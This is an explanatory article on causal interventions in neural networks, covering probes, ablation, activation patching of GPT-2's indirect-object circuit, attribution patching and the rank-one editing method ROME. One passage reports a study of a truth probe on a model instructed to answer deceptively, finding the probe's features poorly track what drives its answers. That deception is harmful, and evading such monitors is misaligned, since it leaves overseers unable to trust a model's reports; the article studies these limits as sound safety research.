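# Causal interventions on neural networks: what activation patching and model editing can show, and whether AI safety research needs them

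## What does it mean to intervene on a neural network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically, and afterwards they stay fixed. When the network processes an input, it computes other numbers, its activations, and the last of these determine the output. Nobody writes the procedure the network follows, so the developers of a large language model can measure what it does much more easily than they can explain how.

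To intervene on a neural network, a researcher deliberately changes an activation or a weight and observes what happens to the output. If deleting a component makes a model fail only at grammar, that component is probably involved in grammar. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, editing their parameters to change their behavior, and predicting how they will act in untested situations.

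Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab point out that a neural network is a closed, deterministic system, and that anyone with the code can follow every multiplication from input to output. But such an account runs to billions of steps and doesn't answer a question like "is this model safe to deploy?" Interventions are experiments that help identify which steps matter.

### The parts of a transformer

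Most language models since GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention part and an MLP part, and each part computes a new vector and adds it to what is already there. For the token at position $i$ and layer $l$, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update as

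$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $a$ is the output of attention and $f$ the output of the MLP. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream, and later papers usually credit this way of describing a transformer to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For every position, each head computes a set of weights over the positions that position may draw on. The weights sum to 1, and the head adds in a mixture of information from those positions in those proportions. In models that write text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream at the last position into a score, called a logit,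 for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

GPT-2 small, which researchers in this area often study, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The newer model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

The final residual stream is the starting vector plus the output of every attention and MLP block, so one can split a logit into the contribution of each block, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) works out. But a component's contribution doesn't fully measure its importance, because later components take their input from the same stream. Removing an early head slightly changes what everything downstream computes, and one has to run the altered model to see how.

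### Why observation is not enough

Researchers usually observe a network with a probe, a small classifier they train to read a property from the network's activations without changing them. If a probe can predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is in the past tense, the activations contain information about tense, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

To complete "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", a model has to use the grammatical number of "boy", which is singular, to give "goes" a higher probability than "go". In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) studied how BERT does this. BERT is a 12-layer transformer from Google that fills in blanks and, unlike GPT-2, uses the words on both sides. Linear probes recovered a noun's number almost perfectly from its activations at every layer. Someone who had only these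 probe results would conclude that the noun's number matters in all 12 layers.

Lasri and colleagues then erased it. They trained a probe, took the direction $\theta$ along which it separates singular from plural, and removed the part of each activation $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{\theta^\top h}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

The researchers removed the directions a linear probe used to find the noun's grammatical number, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the number. Doing this at the first layer reduced BERT's accuracy on the verb by 32 percentage points. The drop was 4 points at layer 8 and zero from layer 9 to layer 12, even though the probe works just as well in those layers before the removal. Removing the same number of random directions barely reduced accuracy at any layer, so disturbing the representation does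 not by itself explain the drop in the lower layers.

In the same experiment at the position of the blank, erasing the noun's number had almost no effect up to layer 8 but lowered performance by 9 to 33 points from layer 9 onwards. By then the information had moved from the noun to the blank, so the model no longer relied on the copy at the noun, though the probe could still read it.

Models often seem to retain information that does not help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses (guessing gives 50%). Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. These architectures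 were older than the transformer, but the same reasoning applies to transformers.

Truth probes are the most relevant case for safety because they could serve as lie detectors. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, which they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's answer responds to it. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

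Removing features that were high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's own features therefore have some effect, but they are a poor guide to what drives the answer. The flips did not make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and 4 changed the other way, and accuracy did not rise. These results come from one probe in one model, although *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar lack of overlap in two even smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

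The reverse mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, some middle-layer activations influence the count even though a probe can barely read the count from them. A researcher who searched only where probes succeed would miss these activations.

### Four kinds of intervention

Researchers have four main ways to change a network.

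| Intervention | What changes | For how long | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | A component's contribution becomes zero, an average, or its value on an unrelated input | One run | Does the behaviour depend on this component? |
| Activation patching | An activation takes the value it has at the same place in another run | One run | Does this activation carry the difference between the two prompts? |
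| Steering | A fixed vector $v$ joins the activation: $h \to h + \alpha v$ | As long as the researcher keeps adding it | Does a push in this direction strengthen or weaken the behaviour? |
| Model editing | The weights themselves: $W \to W + \Delta W$ | Every later run | Can one fact or behaviour change while the rest stays the same? |

The term "ablation" is used loosely. It covers removing only part of an activation, as Lasri and colleagues did by erasing a direction, and cutting the link between two positions in an attention head. Zero is the simplest replacement value, but the component may never take that value in normal use, so many researchers prefer an average.

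Steering can check what a probe measures. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used the directions that probes find for steering as well as for measurement. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that if a probe is accurate but steering along its direction rarely changes the output, the probe has most likely picked up a quirk of the dataset.

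Unlike the other interventions, editing changes the model permanently. The best-known technique adds a small (rank-one) matrix to the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model will, for example, say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Because the change lasts, editing could be used to repair models as well as to study them, but an edit may also alter behavior it wasn't meant to affect.

### Necessity and sufficiency

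All four rest on an idea of causation that Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace to the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis held in 1973 that an event E depends causally on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. In a network, researchers test the first condition, sufficiency, by putting the right activation into a run that lacks the behaviour and seeing whether the behaviour returns. They test the second, necessity, by removing a component and seeing whether the behaviour disappears.

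Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran both tests on a network small enough to check. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the model has to identify the most recent opening bracket that hasn't been closed. After training, the second layer's head puts about 98% or more of its attention on that bracket.

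To test whether this link is necessary, Sharma and colleagues cut it, and accuracy on long-distance pairs fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they cut a random link instead, it fell by 0.014. To test sufficiency, they took a corrupted run, in which the input is altered so that the model no longer gives the right answer, and copied in activations from a clean run. Copying them in before the second layer's attention step restored essentially none of the lost performance, while copying them in at or after that step, at the position of the closing bracket, restored all of it. The retrieval therefore happens at that step and position. A probe could also read the nesting depth from the residual stream fairly well, but ablating the depth directions in the harder versions of the task did not reduce accuracy.

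Both conclusions are conditional. A restored activation is sufficient only given the rest of the network, which has to turn it into an answer. A component can also matter without being necessary, because another component may be able to do its job. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) looked for circuits that handle subject-verb agreement in a language model and found none whose ablation hurt performance much, possibly because several of them do the same work. An ablation without effect can rule out a role for a component only at the place where the researcher intervened. This limits the depth result, because Sharma and colleagues found that depth and distance do play a part in computing where the second-layer head attends once they intervened on the inputs to that computation rather than on the residual stream.

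### From lesions to mediation analysis

Neurologists reasoned this way long before artificial neural networks existed. In 1861 Paul Broca connected a patient's loss of speech with an injury to the left frontal lobe, and lesion studies have inferred function from damage ever since. Lasri and colleagues describe their aim in much the same terms, as damaging the model to make it "forget" a property. But neurologists study permanent injuries whose location they didn't choose, while a researcher can choose which part of a network to damage, undo the damage and then test a nearby part.

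The idea took a while to reach language models. According to Mueller and colleagues, researchers in the late 1980s and 1990s pruned networks until they were small enough to read by hand. In the 2010s models became too large for this, and probes became popular because they scale. Around 2017 and 2018, a few groups began forcing individual neurons on and off. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) then spread the approach, using a method borrowed from medical statistics.

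Suppose a drug cures a disease but also gives patients headaches, and they take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Part of the drug's effect is direct and part runs through the aspirin, the mediator. Vig and colleagues treated the input text as the drug, and a neuron or attention head inside GPT-2 as the aspirin. Their subject was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change that the new word causes:

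$$\text{total effect} = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

To measure the indirect effect of one attention head, we leave "nurse" in the prompt but give the head the value it takes when the prompt has "man". If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.70 (an invented figure), the indirect effect would be 0.70/0.14 − 1 = 4. To measure the direct effect, we put "man" in the prompt and hold the head at its "nurse" value. If the ratio were then 12.6 (also invented), the direct effect would be 89, and this head would carry only a small part of the influence. Because the network is not linear, the two effects need not add up to the total, but Vig and colleagues found that they roughly did for attention heads.

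Measuring an indirect effect in this way is effectively activation patching. Researchers can run a model on the same sentence with and without an intervention, and can repeat this for any number of interventions. Medical trials have to compare averages over groups because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them, which suggested that a behaviour could be traced to specific parts of a model. But the effects of changing the same model's neurons one at a time added up to only 4.0, while changing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. Most of the effect came from neurons acting together, so measuring each neuron separately would have missed it.

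The result of an intervention can depend on where it is made, what replacement value is used, and which other components operate alongside the one being changed. What, then, does a successful intervention prove about where a piece of knowledge or a behaviour is located in the network? And does making AI systems safe require such proof, or would a probe that merely correlates with deception, or a good behavioural test, be enough?

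## How is an activation patching experiment run, and how do its settings change the answer?

An activation patching experiment compares runs of the same model on two nearly identical prompts with different answers. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They found that the model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. To find the parts of the model that determine the name, a researcher can create a second prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Both prompts must have the same number of tokens, so that every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other.

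### The procedure

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, where the answer is "Mary", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, where the answer is "John", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with the value saved in step 1. All later layers then compute from the new value.
4. Score how far the output has moved towards the clean answer.
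5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other site of interest.

Patching each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small separately takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts, and researchers average the results over many pairs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tested how much the settings of this procedure matter, using 500 prompts for the task with Mary and John.

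The usual score starts from the logit difference (LD), which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the model prefers Mary. The recovery score gives the effect of the patch as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

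Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +2.5 after we patch one head. The patch raises the logit difference by 4.5, and the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 6, so recovery is 75%.

The scores of different heads need not add up to 100%, so 75% is not this head's share of the total effect. In the study by Vig and colleagues, the effects of single neurons likewise did not add up to their joint effect. Part of the 75% could also come from the patch damaging the model. If a patch damaged the model so much that both names got the same logit, the logit difference would be 0 and recovery would be 2/6, or 33%, even though the patch carried no information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of this false positive and recommend looking at the logits of the two answers separately, to see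 whether the right one rose or the wrong one only fell.

### What the two prompts have in common

A patch changes only what differs between the two prompts, so it can only find components that behave differently on them. This selectivity is its main advantage over plain ablation, which removes everything an activation carries by zeroing it.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe several prompts that could be paired with "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model tracks the language, and activations from "The Louvre is in" would show where it handles the landmark. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would locate the part of the model that selects which attribute of the landmark to recall.

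The drawback is that an essential component can have no effect in the experiment. For example, if the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", the components that determine that the answer should be a country do the same thing in both runs, so patching them changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest using prompts that differ narrowly when searching for the relevant components, and prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle when checking a finished circuit.

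### Denoising and noising

The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the model's clean-run behavior. Researchers can also do the reverse, called noising, and copy corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the activations they replace are necessary for that behavior.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two made-up circuits to show that the two directions often give different answers. Each circuit has three components, A, B and C, and only C connects to the output. In the AND circuit, C works only if both A and B have their clean values, while in the OR circuit one of them is enough.

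| Circuit | Denoising one component restores the behaviour for | Noising one component breaks the behaviour for |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C only | A, B and C |
| C = A OR B | A, B and C | C only |

Denoising A has no effect in the AND circuit because B is still corrupted, and noising A has no effect in the OR circuit because B is still clean. A researcher who patches one component at a time in only one direction will miss two of the three components in one of these circuits. In real transformers, a head that needs the output of an earlier head can behave like an AND gate, and two heads that do the same job behave like an OR gate.

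The AND case also helps to explain why patches on late layers tend to look impressive. In a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer activates on the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean value already reflects the clean values of everything before it, so restoring it also restores the head's effect on the output without patching the head.

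A set of activations can therefore restore a behaviour completely without containing the whole circuit. For example, a circuit might have two chains of components, A → B → C and D → E → F, where C and F together produce the output. Restoring both B and E, only two of the six components, is sufficient because C and F then compute normally from clean inputs.

To look for the full circuit, a researcher can noise everything outside a proposed set of components and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. This test can still miss a redundant component, because either half of an OR circuit is enough to keep the output correct.

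### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

An ordinary patch can show that an early head matters, but not which later components it acts on. Suppose head A affects the output and head B takes its input from A. A may act only through B, or it may act directly while B amplifies or dampens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell such cases apart. It lets a change in one component, the sender, reach only a chosen receiver. They used it as a form of noising, with four runs:

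1. Run the model on the original sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names and save these activations too.
3. Run the original sentence again with the sender at its value from run 2 and all other attention heads frozen at their values from run 1. Record what the receiver would compute.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the receiver set to the recorded value. Let everything after it compute normally, and measure how much the logit difference falls.

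Freezing the other heads blocks any route from the sender to the receiver that passes through them. The MLPs are not frozen, so a "direct" path in this sense can still run through one.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. With the logits as the receiver, three heads stood out: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). From the end of the sentence, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, "Mary". They also copy what they attend to. When the researchers computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers.

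Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. They used the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine what a head attends to, as the receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influence them. Patching these four heads shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John". They then repeated the search for the inputs of those four heads and arrived at a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

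| Class | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Bring the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
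| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the regular name movers are missing |

The circuit amounts to a simple procedure: find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

Well-chosen prompts also helped show that the S-inhibition heads pass the name movers information about both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and that the position matters more. When Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from a sentence with different names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With outputs from a sentence that had the same names but swapped the first two, it fell to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit.

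To measure the circuit's faithfulness, or how well it reproduces the model's behaviour on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. These sentences keep the grammar but contain no repeated name. The full model has an average logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of this, so they reported that it achieves 87% of the model's performance. They left all the MLPs intact. The model can't do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer, and the circuit doesn't explain what those MLPs contribute.

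A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads, and it was just as faithful, with a gap of only 0.1 from the full model. To tell the circuits apart, they removed the same heads from a circuit and from the full model and checked whether performance fell equally in both. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or entire classes of heads, but the simpler one did not. When they searched for sets that would expose a difference, however, they found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09 even for the 26-head circuit. So the 26 heads reproduce most of the model's normal behaviour on these sentences, but the full model has other mechanisms that appear only when certain heads are removed. For example, when the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference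 dropped by just 5%, because the backup heads made up for the loss.

The account did correctly predict errors on new sentences. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make errors more likely. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the part that introduces the two names and the part about the gift. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name, "John", a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7% in the standard sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

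### How the choice of corruption changes the result

A researcher can corrupt a prompt by replacing a word with a similar one, as in the examples so far, or by adding random noise to the vectors of the important words. Adding noise avoids the need for a matching prompt, and causal tracing, a well-known method for locating facts in a model, uses it. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's word vectors. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can sometimes still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker, so there is nothing for patching to restore.

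To study factual recall, Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They restored the output of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, at the last word of the subject. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact there. When they replaced words instead, the peak was hardly noticeable. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with word replacement, depending on how many layers they restored together.

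Replacing words sometimes concentrates the effect more than adding noise does. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it did so by a factor of up to four on addition and subtraction, while the two methods nearly agreed on multiplication. It would be hard to predict which method will concentrate the effect more on a new task.

The choice between word replacement and noise can also change which components count as important. In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Earlier work had linked heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1 to this task. Using word replacement and measuring logit difference, Zhang and Nanda found all four, along with head 10.4. With noise, they found only 7.10 and 9.1 of those four, plus several heads that earlier work had not linked to the task. Also with noise, head 6.1 appeared harmful when measured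 by logit difference but helpful when measured by probability.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing information. Some evidence comes from the name movers, which put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object in normal sentences. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" swaps the two names' roles, and the heads still work as before. After noise was added, they divided their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after word replacement. If noise puts the model into a state that it never reaches on ordinary text, the experiment may measure how the model behaves in that state. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusions, but they recommend word replacement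 wherever a suitable pair of prompts exists.

The result also depends on which words the researcher corrupts. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, they found all three name movers and none of the S-inhibition heads. Both results are correct. Changing the second "John" changes which name is the answer, and with it the signal that the S-inhibition heads carry, while changing the first two names mainly shows where the model handles the names themselves. A researcher who ran only one version would miss part of the circuit without knowing it.

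### How the choice of measure changes the result

Zhang and Nanda compared the logit difference with two other measures. One is the probability of the right answer. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's whole distribution over next tokens, $P$, is from the distribution in the clean run, $P_{\text{clean}}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_{t} P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

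The sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary. A patch scores well if it lowers the divergence.

Probability has the advantage of measuring what the model will output, but it responds unevenly to changes in the logits. Adding 2 to one token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7% but a probability of 50% to 88%. The same contribution from a head can therefore look negligible or decisive depending on the token's starting probability. Logits suit transformers better because each component adds its output to the residual stream, and these additions carry over almost directly to the logits.

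Probability is particularly bad at detecting components that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second name, the probability of the original answer in the corrupted run was 0.03. Patching a harmful head can't push a probability below zero, so the largest possible negative effect was −0.03. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant −0.027 or lower. Head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, scored −0.022 and missed the threshold, although the logit difference and the KL divergence both detected it. After a stronger corruption that replaced all three names, the probability of the original answer was 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither negative name mover.

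The measure also affects where factual recall seems to happen. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of patching MLPs at the last word of the subject with the total for the words in the middle of the subject. With word replacement, the last word was 4.33 times as important by probability and 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle words were more important by logit difference.

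Restoring several layers at once also accounts for part of these results. Researchers studying factual recall often do this because restoring a single layer has little effect. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, the peak effect for a window of 3, 5 or 10 layers was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. The layers in a window may do something together that none of them does alone, or restoring all of them may keep corrupted information from getting back in. A peak at layer 16 on such a plot therefore shows the effect of restoring a group of layers around 16.

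Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference for most purposes, partly because it ignores components that raise the logits of all names equally. They consider the KL divergence a reasonable alternative, though it also registers changes unrelated to the task. It doesn't reliably solve the problem with negative heads either, since only the logit difference picked out the negative name movers when they replaced the first two names with random ones. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, since this takes almost no extra computation once the model has run. They trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

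Zhang and Nanda used only denoising, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they did not test whether noising is equally sensitive to these choices.

### Attribution patching

Running the model once for every component is practical in GPT-2 small, but Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 1,024 attention heads. Searching over single neurons or the connections between components takes many more runs. In 2023 Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates all of the effects at once.

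Let $a$ be an activation in the corrupted run, $a + \delta$ its value in the clean run, and $M$ the score, such as the logit difference. The true effect of a patch is $\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$. Attribution patching assumes that the score changes in a straight line between the two values, with the slope it has at $a$:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ measures how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in each number in $a$. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradient for every activation in the network. The whole search therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that a version of the method scored all 32,491 connections in GPT-2, over 100 examples, in 1.6 seconds.

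The estimate is inaccurate when the score is a curved function of the activation. Suppose an activation is a single number and the score is $M(a) = 5a - a^2$. At $a = 1$ the slope is 3. If patching changes $a$ from 1 to its clean value of 3, then $\delta = 2$ and attribution patching predicts an effect of 6. The actual effect is $M(3) - M(1) = 6 - 4 = 2$.

Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with real patches in models of up to 9 billion parameters. The median error was 4 to 7% for attention heads in four models, 33 to 35% for MLP neurons before their activation function, and 42 to 45% for the residual stream. The error also depended heavily on the task. For the five heads with the largest true effects, the average error was 7% when Gemma-2-2B compared numbers, but 53% when Llama-3.1-8B recalled facts and 69% when Pythia-410M, a small research model, did so. For Pythia, only 31% of the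 five heads that attribution patching ranked highest were among the true top five.

In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest effect according to real patches, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. (Zhang and Wang describe it as a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues had identified it as a previous-token head.) Researchers commonly use attribution patching to draw up a shortlist, then run real patches on the shortlisted heads. This removes heads whose effects were overestimated, but it would miss a head like 4.11, which would not have made a shortlist of 20.

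Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Correcting only for curvature at the patched component made matters worse, with errors above 750%. Zhang and Wang instead add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, which measures how the slope changes. In the example with $5a - a^2$, the second derivative is −2, so the correction is ½ × (−2) × 2² = −4 and the estimate becomes exactly 2. A second backward pass can compute this term without writing out the whole matrix.

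On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the correction reduced the error for the top five heads from 18% to 12%. When Zhang and Wang divided the move from $a$ to $a + \delta$ into five steps, the error fell to 3%. On the same task in Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps brought it down to 18%. The correction hardly helped on factual recall, where even five steps only reduced the error in Llama-3.1-8B from 53% to 49%.

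A large correction relative to the original estimate can also be a sign that the estimate is inaccurate. In a test on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang flagged every component for which the ratio of correction to original estimate exceeded 0.3. This caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of the flagged estimates were that far off. It correctly flagged head 4.11, whose ratio was 1.32.

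EAP-IG, a popular variant, scores the connections between components and averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. It moves all the activations together, so each connection's score includes the effects of interactions between components and does not estimate what patching that connection alone would do. A variance analysis by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2026), cited by Zhang and Wang, found that EAP-IG's results are unstable when the prompts or the method's settings change. Anyone who finds a circuit this way should therefore repeat the search with other prompts and settings, and check the important connections by actually patching them.

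## How is a fact edited in a model's weights, and how far does the edit reach?

An edit to the weights lasts, so researchers can question the edited model in any wording and see what else has changed. They usually test editing methods on false claims, such as "The Space Needle is in Paris", because a model that gives the false answer almost certainly got it from the edit. A good edit should make the model answer "Paris" however someone phrases the question, without changing what it knows about other buildings.

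### An MLP layer as a memory

The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It treats part of an MLP layer as a memory that takes in one vector, the key, and returns another, the value.

An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first turns the residual stream at one position into a longer vector, and a nonlinear function then brings the negative entries close to zero. The second matrix, $W$, turns the result into the vector that the layer adds back to the residual stream. In ROME, the input to $W$ is the key and its output is the value. For a fact about the Space Needle, the key represents the Space Needle and the value represents what the model recalls about it.

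A single matrix can hold many such pairs. If two keys $k_1$ and $k_2$ have length 1 and are at right angles, the matrix $W = v_1k_1^\top + v_2k_2^\top$ returns exactly $v_1$ for $k_1$ and $v_2$ for $k_2$. A model has far more facts than its keys have dimensions, so the keys can't all be at right angles. $W$ can then only keep the total squared error $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$ small, where the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are the values.

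Nobody has a list of the pairs in a trained model, so Meng and colleagues assume that training has found the best $W$ for some list. They then need only the matrix $C = KK^\top$, which summarises how often and how strongly the keys point in each direction. They estimate $C$ from the keys that occur when the model processes a sample of Wikipedia.

### How ROME writes a new fact

To get the key $k_*$, Meng and colleagues run the model on text that ends in "Space Needle" and record the input to $W$ at the last token of the name. They do this in one middle layer, which they picked with the help of causal tracing. The key varies a little with the preceding text, so they average it over 50 short random prefixes.

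The value $v_*$ is found by optimisation. With all the weights fixed, the optimisation searches for a vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris" when the vector replaces the MLP's output at that position. It minimises the negative log probability of "Paris" and a KL divergence that keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

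The last step finds a new matrix $W'$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the old pairs as little as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert W'K - V\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W'k_* = v_*$$

This is a least-squares problem with a constraint, and a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ solves it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

The old matrix solved the same problem without the constraint, so $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric, this means

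$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Putting this into the constraint $W'k_* = v_*$ gives the multipliers:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The numerator is the difference between the new value and what the memory returns now, and the denominator is a number that scales it. The change to $W$ is a column vector times a row vector, which is a rank-one matrix.

### What happens to the other keys

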